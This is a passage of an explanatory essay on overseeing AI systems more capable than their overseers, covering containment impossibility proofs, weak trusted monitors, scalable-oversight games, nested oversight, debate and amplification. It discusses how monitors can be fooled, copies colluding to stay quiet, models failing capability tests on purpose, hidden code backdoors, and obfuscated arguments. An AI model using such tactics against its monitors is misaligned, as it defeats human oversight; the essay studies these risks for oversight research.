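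It is less certain whether these proofs were beyond human insight. Mathematicians had failed to find them, but might have succeeded with more time. They may understand the proofs well enough now, and nobody has shown that people could not grasp them.

The results are more mixed in a much larger set that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the set contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had a formal version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because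 of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

Readers have to check the remaining results by slower methods. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts can take months or years to review a major result, and that the independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted had not endorsed these results. OpenAI had met the same difficulty in February with its attempts at ten research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Overseers can therefore use machine checking only where a person or system has put the argument into a form that a machine can check.

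The October results also do not show which advantage produced them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics used a large swarm of agents. Most of the results therefore did not require a swarm. But a single agent might succeed because it thinks of better ideas or because it tries ordinary ones very quickly, and it could do a great deal of either in three hours of computing.

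Machine checking works so well here because mathematics is a formal domain. A proof has a fixed starting point, a precise conclusion, and rules that determine whether each step is allowed. Everything needed to check it is on the page. A plan to reorganise a hospital has none of these features. Its success depends on how nurses will respond and whether a supplier is honest, and no rule determines whether the result counts as harm. A computer could verify the plan's arithmetic without detecting that the author had lied about the number of beds.

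For some software, engineers can state precisely what a program should do and prove that it does it. An overseer could demand such a proof and ignore how the system found it. For most other plans, he would first need a precise definition of "harmless", which nobody has. He might still make progress by splitting a hard question into easier ones, but a machine could not check the answers with the same certainty.

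### An impossibility proof about any computer

The well-known paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that this kind of certainty is impossible for any superintelligence, because the limits of computing rule out "total containment" in principle. If the proof used something about superior intelligence, it would help show which kind of superintelligence could get past an overseer.

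The proof begins with the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Now suppose that somebody had a perfect harm checker, which always determined correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I, and run T where it cannot affect the outside world.
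2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so the harm checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops.
4. Since this would work for every T and I, the harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They also assume that it has at least one way to harm people, but nothing else about its abilities. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". So a clerk with enough paper meets the first assumption, as does a laptop with unlimited memory.

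The proof does not rely on speed, number or quality. It also does not rely on private information or any wish to deceive, since the checker may see the whole program. A superintelligent computer trying to predict which programs on an ordinary laptop were harmful would face the same limit. We therefore cannot learn anything from the theorem about a capability gap between a system and its overseer.

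The theorem also concerns an unusually demanding overseer. It rules out one who never lets a harmful program through and never blocks a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allows it to act. An overseer who blocks every program he cannot prove safe within an hour never lets a harmful one through, if his proofs are sound. He fails the definition because he also blocks many harmless programs, but those mistakes lead to lost money rather than deaths.

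The paper concedes that we use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe, and that in the best case the error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful could be arbitrarily small, though never zero. An earlier version by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claimed that containment, rather than "total" containment, was impossible, and lacked the remark about the error rate. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), itself pessimistic about containing powerful AI, already observed that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

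*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), develops this objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers can prove things about a particular program even though no method works for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own work. CSER answers that developers could in principle build one that doesn't, and that the problems we want solved don't require it to. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice, which is a more serious worry for overseers than Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem.

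The busy beaver problem, which the paper uses to show how hard prediction can be, supports the same distinction. A busy beaver is a simple Turing machine that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before stopping. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. The best five-state machine known stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2021 the paper listed about 40 others whose behaviour nobody had determined. In 2024, online enthusiasts working together settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

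Fox raises a narrower objection to another argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, that we may be unable to tell when superintelligence has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what a program computes. Fox points out that we may also care about how a machine computes, including how long it takes and how many internal states it has, and that some of these traits are easy to decide. He concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral is not necessarily impossible.

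Developers can avoid the theorem by building systems that always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size, so an overseer could in principle test every input. But for an input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, the overseer would have about 2 × 10^90 cases to test. Melo and colleagues suggest instead using a program that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe one. They call writing a program that judges harm correctly the main difficulty.

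Melo and colleagues also observe that proving things about every possible program on a finite computer would take a much bigger computer, and checking that one would take a bigger one still. This makes the relative capability of system and overseer matter, unlike in the original theorem. But the overseer's disadvantage is a lack of computing power, and it arises only if he insists on a method that works for every program.

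## Weaker AI monitors: weaker in what respect?

An overseer who lacks computing power, time or staff can use another AI system as a monitor. Developers can run the monitor on the same kind of hardware as the system it watches, so it can think just as fast, and they can start a new copy of the monitor for each new copy of the system. Vinge's prisoner had almost two years to prepare each message because his human keeper took a minute to reply. A keeper running at the prisoner's speed could study each message for as long as the prisoner had spent writing it.

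The monitor also has less to do, because a system may try twenty approaches before one works, while its monitor may only have to read the final output. Whether the overseers face a gap in speed or number therefore depends largely on how much they are willing to spend. It is harder for them to buy better thinking than the system's, or knowledge of what it intends, and spending more on monitors doesn't make the person who receives the alarms any faster.

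### The person who receives the alarms

In the earlier auditing example, overseers read 200 of 20,000 pieces of work each day, chosen at random, and recognised half of the faults they read, so they caught a single bad act 0.5% of the time. Suppose an AI monitor now reads all 20,000 pieces and passes on the 200 that look most suspicious, and a bad act has a 60% chance of being among them. The overseers then catch it with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, sixty times as often as before. The monitor helps this much because it reads everything, even though it misses two bad acts in five and, on a day with only one bad act, at least 199 of its 200 alarms are false.

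Improving the monitor further soon stops helping. Even if it always sent the bad act to the overseers, they would catch it only half the time, because they would still recognise only half of the faults they saw. The monitor could tell them what to look for, which would help with faults that people can see once pointed out. If they still couldn't see the fault, they would have to decide whether to believe the monitor. They could let it block work by itself, but then nobody would check its decisions, and it would block at least 199 harmless pieces of work on such a day.

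A person's slowness matters most when the system can do harm while an alarm waits in his inbox. Overseers can avoid this by letting the monitor pause the system until someone has reviewed the alarm. A false alarm then wastes some working time, but the person can take as long as he needs. If the pauses happen several times a day, though, a company in a hurry may soon restrict the monitor to sending reports.

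### What the monitor does not know

Even an exact copy of a system can know less than the system does. Suppose a system has spent all day in a company's accounts, and the copy monitoring it sees only the payment it finally orders. The copy may have no way of knowing that the invoice is false. Overseers can close most of this gap by giving the monitor access to the accounts, which it can read as quickly as the system did. They can also tell the monitor things they hide from the system, such as which jobs are traps.

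An AI monitor has no direct access to the intentions of the system it monitors. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it may find an aim that the answer conceals. This helps only while the written reasoning remains informative, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Without informative reasoning, an AI monitor has to infer intentions from behavior, as a human overseer does.

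### Trust that rests on incapacity

The easiest way to match an AI system's speed and number is to use copies of it as monitors. But if the system is working against its users, its copies may be too, and they would only have to agree to keep quiet. Control protocols are procedures for using an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. To avoid this collusion, some of them rely on a trusted monitor that is weaker than the system it watches.

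People rely on a trusted monitor because they think it is too weak, or too well understood, to work against them. Weakness is a convenient reason for trust because users don't have to know the monitor's goals. To help a dishonest system, the monitor would have to realise that it could, pick out the few alarms worth suppressing, guess which of them its users had planted as tests, and do this for months without a mistake. A model that can't plan that far ahead can't do this reliably.

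A monitor too weak to plot against its overseers can still be fooled by the system it watches. Its weakness makes it more trustworthy but may also make it less useful. How much less depends on whether plotting and detecting plots require the same abilities.

A monitor can detect some misconduct without being able to scheme. For example, it doesn't have to be able to plan in order to compare every payment with a list of approved suppliers. Other misconduct takes more thought to detect. If a plan is as strange to its readers as the blueprint of an air conditioner would be to someone in the tenth century, a monitor would have to follow some of the system's thinking to see the harm in it, and a model that can do that may also be able to plan a betrayal. But recognising a plan usually takes less ability than inventing it, so there is probably some range of ability in which a monitor can see the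 harm in plans it could not have devised and is still too weak to scheme, though nobody knows how wide that range is.

A monitor that is weaker in quality can still have an advantage in numbers. Suppose an old, cheap model has a 10% chance of noticing a certain fault each time it reads a program. If the readings are independent, 22 of them give it a 90% chance of noticing the fault at least once (1 − 0.9^22). Repetition helps if the model misses the fault by chance, but if it doesn't understand what the program does, it will probably miss the fault all 22 times.

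Overseers also have to establish that the monitor really is weak. A model that fails a planning test may be unable to plan, or it may plan well enough to fail on purpose. Deliberate failure is hardly a concern with a small model that can barely keep track of a conversation, but it becomes a more serious one as the models overseers want to use become more capable. Overseers would not have this problem with a monitor they trusted because they understood its aims, but aims are much harder to establish than weakness.

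### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A monitor may be as capable as the system it watches and still miss its errors because it makes the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models do this. Two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their mistakes have nothing in common. For example, if each answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

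similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two models actually agreed on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full version of the measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each possible answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

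Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because a more accurate model deserves higher marks and also tends to agree more with a capable judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine.

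One of the judges, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Shared errors could explain this even if the judge wasn't biased toward related models. If both Qwen models had learned the same false claim, the judge would mark an answer that repeated it as correct.

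Models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models become more capable. When Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band, the more accurate models had more of their mistakes in common. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which could become a serious problem for overseers who hope to make up for one monitor's weaknesses by adding others.

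Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of bad acts. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same act only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose none of them can recognise the same 10% of bad acts, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, but all three miss the same act about 10.1% of the time. Adding a hundred more monitors that can't recognise those acts would not bring that below 10%.

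A weaker monitor may have an advantage because it is less likely to share the system's blind spots. Goel and colleagues found some support for this in training, using four small models to label data for three larger ones on 15 tasks. The more similar the small and large models' mistakes had been on a task, the less the larger models gained (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). The larger models also sometimes learned things from the small models' labels that they would not have learned otherwise. When trained on those labels, they correctly answered 42% of the questions that the small model got right and the large one got wrong even after training on correct answers.

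The experiment also shows that a "weak" supervisor can start out more accurate than the model it trains. Researchers call this kind of training weak-to-strong because the supervisor is the smaller model. But these supervisors had already been trained on the tasks and were right 79.2% of the time on average, while the larger models started at 75.1% and finished at 82.5%.

The study shows a correlation between similarity and higher marks. Nobody has tested directly whether similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also making it less capable. The study also covers only honest mistakes on exam questions. A model that was trying to hide something might find a similar monitor even easier to deceive, because it would have a good idea of what the monitor would miss.

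### Guards and adversaries in four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much worse a monitor performs when it is weaker than a system that is trying to deceive it. They had 14 language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an adversary. With a few exceptions, every model played both roles against every other, so a guard might face a much stronger or much weaker adversary.

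From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings in each game, E_G as a guard and E_H as an adversary. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between them matters. The guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, the guard wins half the time. If the adversary is 200 points ahead, the guard wins about 24% of the time, and at 400 points it wins about 9%. The researchers measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

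They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general ability *g* in a simple way. Below some level *g*₁ the model is too weak to play properly, and slightly more ability makes no difference. Above a higher level *g*₂ it already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two, its rating rises in a straight line:

- E = E₁ if *g* ≤ *g*₁
- E = E₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
- E = E₂ if *g* ≥ *g*₂

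The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

A counting game showed all three parts of this curve. Two players take turns counting upwards, each adding between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then replying to each of the opponent's turns so that the two turns together add five numbers, which takes him to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. The weakest models wrote programs that played badly, better models wrote better programs, and the best models' programs left nothing to improve. Even a superintelligence could not beat a first player who used this strategy. Likewise, if a weaker monitor's task had a plateau that the monitor could reach and that favoured the guard, the adversary's extra intelligence would make no difference.

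The four games that concern oversight are less tidy. In Mafia, a party game, five guards try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two adversaries argue opposite sides of a question and the guard decides who is right. In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a fault in a program and the guard inspects the program. In Wargames, the adversary plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, the guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won. The table describes the slopes in words. It also gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds if the system is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability and the overseers make the best use of intermediate models, as explained below.

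| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises, but less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rate in Debate is almost worthless, even though it is much higher than the others, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

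The slopes are more encouraging, because in three of the four games extra ability helps the guard more than the adversary. If both sides improved together, the guard would do better against the adversary in those games. The pattern isn't perfectly reliable, since more capable judges hardly did better on one of the four question sets used for Debate. The researchers' forum summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the adversary's rating in Wargames as rising slowly, whereas the paper calls it mostly constant.

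### Better programmers, no better at deceiving

In Backdoor Code, the adversary gains much more from extra ability than the guard does, so this game seems to be the bad case. An adversary could lose either because its fault didn't work or because the guard noticed it. A fault didn't work if the altered program failed its ordinary tests or ran correctly when it was supposed to go wrong. Stronger models produced more working faults, but the guard was no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it.

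The adversary's rating can therefore rise without any improvement in deception. Suppose a guard misses half of all working faults, regardless of which model wrote them. A model whose faults work 40% of the time beats this guard in 20% of games, and one whose faults work 80% of the time beats it in 40%. By the Elo formula, the second model's rating is about 170 points higher because it is better at programming, though its faults are no better hidden. The second model can gain only about 70 more points this way, because even a model whose faults always worked would win only half its games.

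Engels and colleagues assumed no such limit when they estimated the 10.0%. They had to extend the straight lines a long way, because their strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart. Within that range, even the strongest adversaries won hardly more than half their games against the weakest guards. Later models may learn to hide faults better, and the line could then keep rising, but there was no sign of this in these games. The other three percentages also depend on lines extended beyond the models tested.

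Engels and colleagues say the faults were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. A human reader might have caught some that the AI guards missed, if given the right program to read. The adversaries also misbehaved because they were instructed to, so they may not have done everything that a system with its own reasons to deceive would do.

### One number for ability

An adversary may have a higher rating because it spends longer on each answer, keeps the best of a hundred attempts, or has better ideas. Like Ngo's measure of how many experts a system can beat, the rating does not distinguish between these cases. The results therefore don't show whether speed, number or quality defeats a monitor.

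The models in Mafia and Wargames probably differed more in quality than in speed or number. Players took turns, so thinking faster brought no extra moves, and the number of players on each side was fixed. The differences therefore came mainly from what each model could do with the same opportunities. But all 14 were ordinary language models of roughly the same generation, so the gap in quality between any two was small, far smaller than the gap between a person and a dog.

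The adversaries also had private information in some of the games. The secret player in Mafia knows his own role, and whoever plants a fault in a program knows where it is. A low success rate for the guard may therefore be partly due to the rules of the game, even when the adversary is also the stronger model.

Chatbot Arena ratings, the measure of general ability, partly reflect which style of answer voters like, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Using a single rating also assumes that equally rated adversaries are equally difficult for every guard. The results of Goel and colleagues suggest otherwise, since their judges treated equally accurate models differently depending on how much the models' mistakes overlapped with the judges' own.

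Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the slopes need measuring again, preferably with separate tests for extra thinking time, extra copies and better models.

More recent work has not yet done this, but it looks more directly at deception. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) studies negotiations between language models of unequal ability, and its central question is whether stronger models exploit the limits of weaker supervisors. It cites an earlier study, *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, in which strong models did what their weak supervisors expected where the supervisors could judge the result, but misbehaved where they could not. The effect appeared in every setting and grew with the capability gap.

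Backdoor Code found that stronger models deceived the guard no more often once their faults worked. This need not conflict with the earlier study, because the guard had the whole program in front of it, while the earlier study's supervisors could not evaluate the areas where the misbehaviour occurred. A supervisor can't correct behaviour it can't evaluate, and the model needn't have planned to exploit this. Overseers could close such a gap by supplying what the supervisor lacks, unless the supervisor is too weak to use it.

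### Climbing in small steps

Overseers may be able to use a weak trusted monitor on a much stronger system indirectly, through nested oversight. The monitor first oversees a model slightly stronger than itself. If that goes well, the overseers treat that model as trusted and have it oversee a stronger one, repeating this until they reach the system they are worried about. Engels and colleagues worked out when this helps.

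Suppose the final system is *A* points ahead of the first guard in general ability and *D* points ahead of it in the game, and that both slopes are 1. If the overseers divide the climb into *n* equal steps, the adversary's lead over the guard in the game at each step is

*D* − *A* + *A*/*n*.

All *n* steps must succeed, so the Elo formula gives an overall chance of success of

(1 + 10^((*D* − *A* + *A*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*).

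If a system is 800 points ahead in general ability and its rating as an adversary equals the first guard's rating as a guard, then *A* = 800 and *D* = 0. With a single step, the guard wins 50% of the time. With two steps, the guard is 400 points ahead each time and wins each contest with probability 10/11, so both steps succeed about 83% of the time. With five steps, the guard is 640 points ahead each time and wins each contest about 97.6% of the time, so all five succeed about 88% of the time. Further steps slightly lower the overall success rate, because each adds another chance of failure. With twenty steps, all succeed only about 78% of the time.

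Nesting works so well here because the game strongly favours the guard. If an adversary needs 800 points of extra general ability to draw level, a guard facing an adversary of equal general ability wins 99% of the time, and small steps keep each contest close to those odds. Now suppose the game favours neither side when their general abilities are equal, so that *D* is also 800. Nesting then succeeds about 1% of the time with one step, 0.8% with two and 0.2% with five. Smaller steps make each contest more even, but the guards have to win all of them. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in a neutral game like this.

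In three of the games in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the best number of steps grows with the gap, and in Backdoor Code two steps are best for a range of gaps. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps in each case, so nesting can't improve on them. According to the paper, success falls quickly towards zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, though in Debate it levels off near the 50% expected from guessing.

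Even the favourable example becomes much less safe if overseers have to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt independently has an 88% chance of success, and a single failure would mean losing control for good, they would have only about a 47% chance of getting through six attempts.

The calculation also assumes that a model caught by its monitor can become a trusted monitor itself. Catching a model does not make it trustworthy, so the overseers would have to correct whatever was wrong with it and then confirm that the fix worked. A model that behaved well only until it gained their trust could pass that check. They can trust the first monitor because it is too weak to scheme, but the last one has to be nearly as capable as the system it watches, so they need some other reason to trust it.

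## What the proofs about weaker judges assume

Overseers might not need to trust any capable AI system if they could set two against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

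Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge has followed one line of argument, chosen by opponents who each wanted to find the other's weakest point, without comparing the two places in every respect.

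The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues' proof is about ideal players, and they treat whether the claim holds for real people and systems as an empirical question.

### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

The proof comes from complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them. A polynomial-time judge does an amount of work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. For a question of 100 symbols, the cube is a million steps, whereas a method whose work doubled with every symbol would take about 10^30. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, it may need only a modest amount and still run for longer than the age of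 the universe. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Irving and colleagues show that for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. With *H* as the judge and *q* as the question, Alice is right exactly when

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

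In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement *x*₃, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. Complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can take this form. The judge doesn't have to explore every possible exchange, because perfect players pick out the one that matters. Similarly, an amateur can see which of two Go professionals has won by counting the score, even if he could not have judged any of their moves.

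A long calculation shows how this saves the judge work. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries, everyone agrees on the opening balance, and Alice overstates the closing balance by £10. The judge has time to check one entry.

1. Alice must state the balance after entry 512.
2. If she gives the true figure, there must be a mistake in the second half, since she gets from a true balance to a false one. If she gives a false figure, there must be a mistake in the first half. Bob names a half that contains a mistake.
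3. Alice states the balance in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. The disputed stretch shrinks from 512 entries to 256, then to 128, and so on.
4. After ten rounds only one entry is left, with Alice's balances before and after it. The judge does one sum and sees that she is wrong.

If Alice had told the truth throughout, the last entry would have been correct whichever halves Bob chose. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round, so about a million entries would take twenty rounds.

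Debate here bridges a gap in the amount of computation. A judge who worked 1,024 times as fast could have checked the whole ledger himself, and 1,024 clerks could have checked one entry each if all the running balances had been written down. Debate makes up for the judge's lack of speed or staff, but it does not help him understand an entry.

The judge also needs an entry he can trust. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Debate can reduce some gaps in information, because debaters can show the judge the relevant lines of a file he has no time to read, provided they cannot fake them. It is less clear how they could show him what Alice intends. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activity. They think this would make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to discover, though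 perhaps not to refute.

The proof assumes that the debaters play well and want only to win. A system with other aims might lose a debate on purpose, and according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), even a system that answers honestly may have such aims. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger might tell lies that the weaker cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model ensures this, but neither copy will challenge a falsehood that both believe.

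### Steps the judge cannot grasp

The judge must decide the last step correctly, which is easy in a ledger. Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that it must be unique, much as a computer can check a formal proof without understanding it.

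Most reasoning fits these assumptions less well. People constantly use complex concepts in ways that nobody has managed to formalise, which Irving and colleagues list among their reasons to worry. Suppose two medical systems disagree about a patient, and the dispute narrows to whether his walk looks slightly wrong. A neurologist could tell at a glance, but a judge without her training could watch a film of the patient walking for a week and still not know, and no rule about the meaning of words would help him.

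Debate can still bridge part of a gap in quality, because the judge does not have to think of any of the arguments. For example, an opponent would have a strong reason to tell the tenth-century householder what he doesn't know about gases, and could suggest an experiment for him to try. Debate therefore gives an overseer some protection against plans he could never have invented, and even against some whose harm he would not have recognised by himself. It cannot protect him if he would not recognise the harm however well somebody explained it.

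### A bet on many small thoughts

Amplification, a related method, relies more explicitly on explanations of this kind being available. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a question that is too hard for him into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines their answers. The researchers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can help with harder questions, and the process repeats. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described each round as teaching the model to imitate a tree of workers one level deeper.

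For example, a city might have to choose between two transit designs. The person could ask which would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost divides again into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. If each question divides into ten and there are six levels, the bottom level has a million questions. A person would need about 125 working years to answer them at fifteen minutes each, but the trained model would not have to go through them one by one.

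A model trained by amplification approximates a very large team of people with ordinary abilities, which is close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Amplification therefore relies on the assumption that enough small, ordinary thoughts add up to any insight a task needs.

The bet has some support. Christiano and colleagues assume only that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. The improvement can be small, the copies can work one after another, and there are no office politics to manage. Human organisations often outperform individuals under worse conditions. A tree of questions can also hold an enormous amount of work. With ten branches at each of twelve levels, it has a trillion questions at the bottom, which would take about 125 million working years at fifteen minutes each. By the earlier rough estimate, getting from the tenth century to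 modern technology took 50 million years of work.

Small improvements do not always add up to a large one. If the first round of amplification made a model 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Someone who studies a subject for ten years also remembers what he learned along the way, while a worker with fifteen minutes has to get everything from notes. Even many notes may be a poor substitute for that memory if an insight depends on having the whole problem in mind at once.

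Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. Models trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained in the ordinary way on correct answers. However, a hand-written program divided up the questions, and the researchers say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide real tasks.

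If the bet fails, then on some questions every line of argument reaches a step that no ordinary person could judge, however finely the debaters divided it. A liar would steer the debate towards such a step. The judge would have to guess, and more time or staff would not improve his guess. A gap in quality would then remain even with perfect debaters.

The judge could still refuse to accept either answer, as long as he could tell when he couldn't judge between them. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it.

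Debate and amplification rely on similar assumptions, and Irving and colleagues regard them as nearly equivalent in theory. People have slightly less to do in debate, because an opponent looks for the right sub-question, while in at least the basic form of amplification a person has to think of it.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even if the judge can understand every step of an argument, somebody has to find the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 *Debate update* reported that when people debated physics problems before human judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In the worst case, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

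They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test can prove that it is a product of smaller numbers without finding them, and nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false. His opponent knows this from the test, but she would have to factor the number to be sure which one to attack. He can also reply that her proof of the test must contain a mistake, although he can't say where.

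Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work in a debate, since the two arguments look so different. But they thought that for every physics question they had been studying, someone could construct an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

In the ledger, Bob could always find a half that contained a mistake because he could add up the entries himself. The 2018 proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so they can always do the equivalent. If Bob had to guess at each of the ten halvings, and only one entry was wrong, he would reach it on average once in 1,024 attempts. Equal ability therefore doesn't guarantee that the honest debater can expose a lie, because he may have to solve a much harder problem than the liar did.

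Checking an argument's steps at random usually misses a single flaw, so it helps only if the argument would need many flaws to be wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for this kind of search. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which are roughly those with a written argument short enough for a judge to check using random sampling. Researchers generally believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

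A gap in concepts can cause this problem even when no single step is hard. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Her concepts keep her own reasoning short, and she may trust them because of long experience. Spelled out in ordinary steps, the argument could become so long that even she couldn't find a mistake in it. Debate would then have turned a gap in the quality of thinking into a gap in the number of steps the expert and the judge would need, without closing it.

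Amplification has a similar problem. In the discussion of their post, Barnes explained that a question may be broken into sub-questions that the model cannot answer. The person combining the answers can't always distinguish such a breakdown from a good one without expanding the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make Alice write out every step before Bob replies. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) analyse this method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treating human judgement as a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult. They prove that for a calculation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps of work, or roughly 20 million when *T* is a million, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements,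 however large *T* is.

This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Thinking a million times faster than his opponent doesn't help him, because everything he relies on is written down and she has time to go through it. For questions of this kind, the theorem is a good answer to the claim that a fast enough system could always deceive its overseers.

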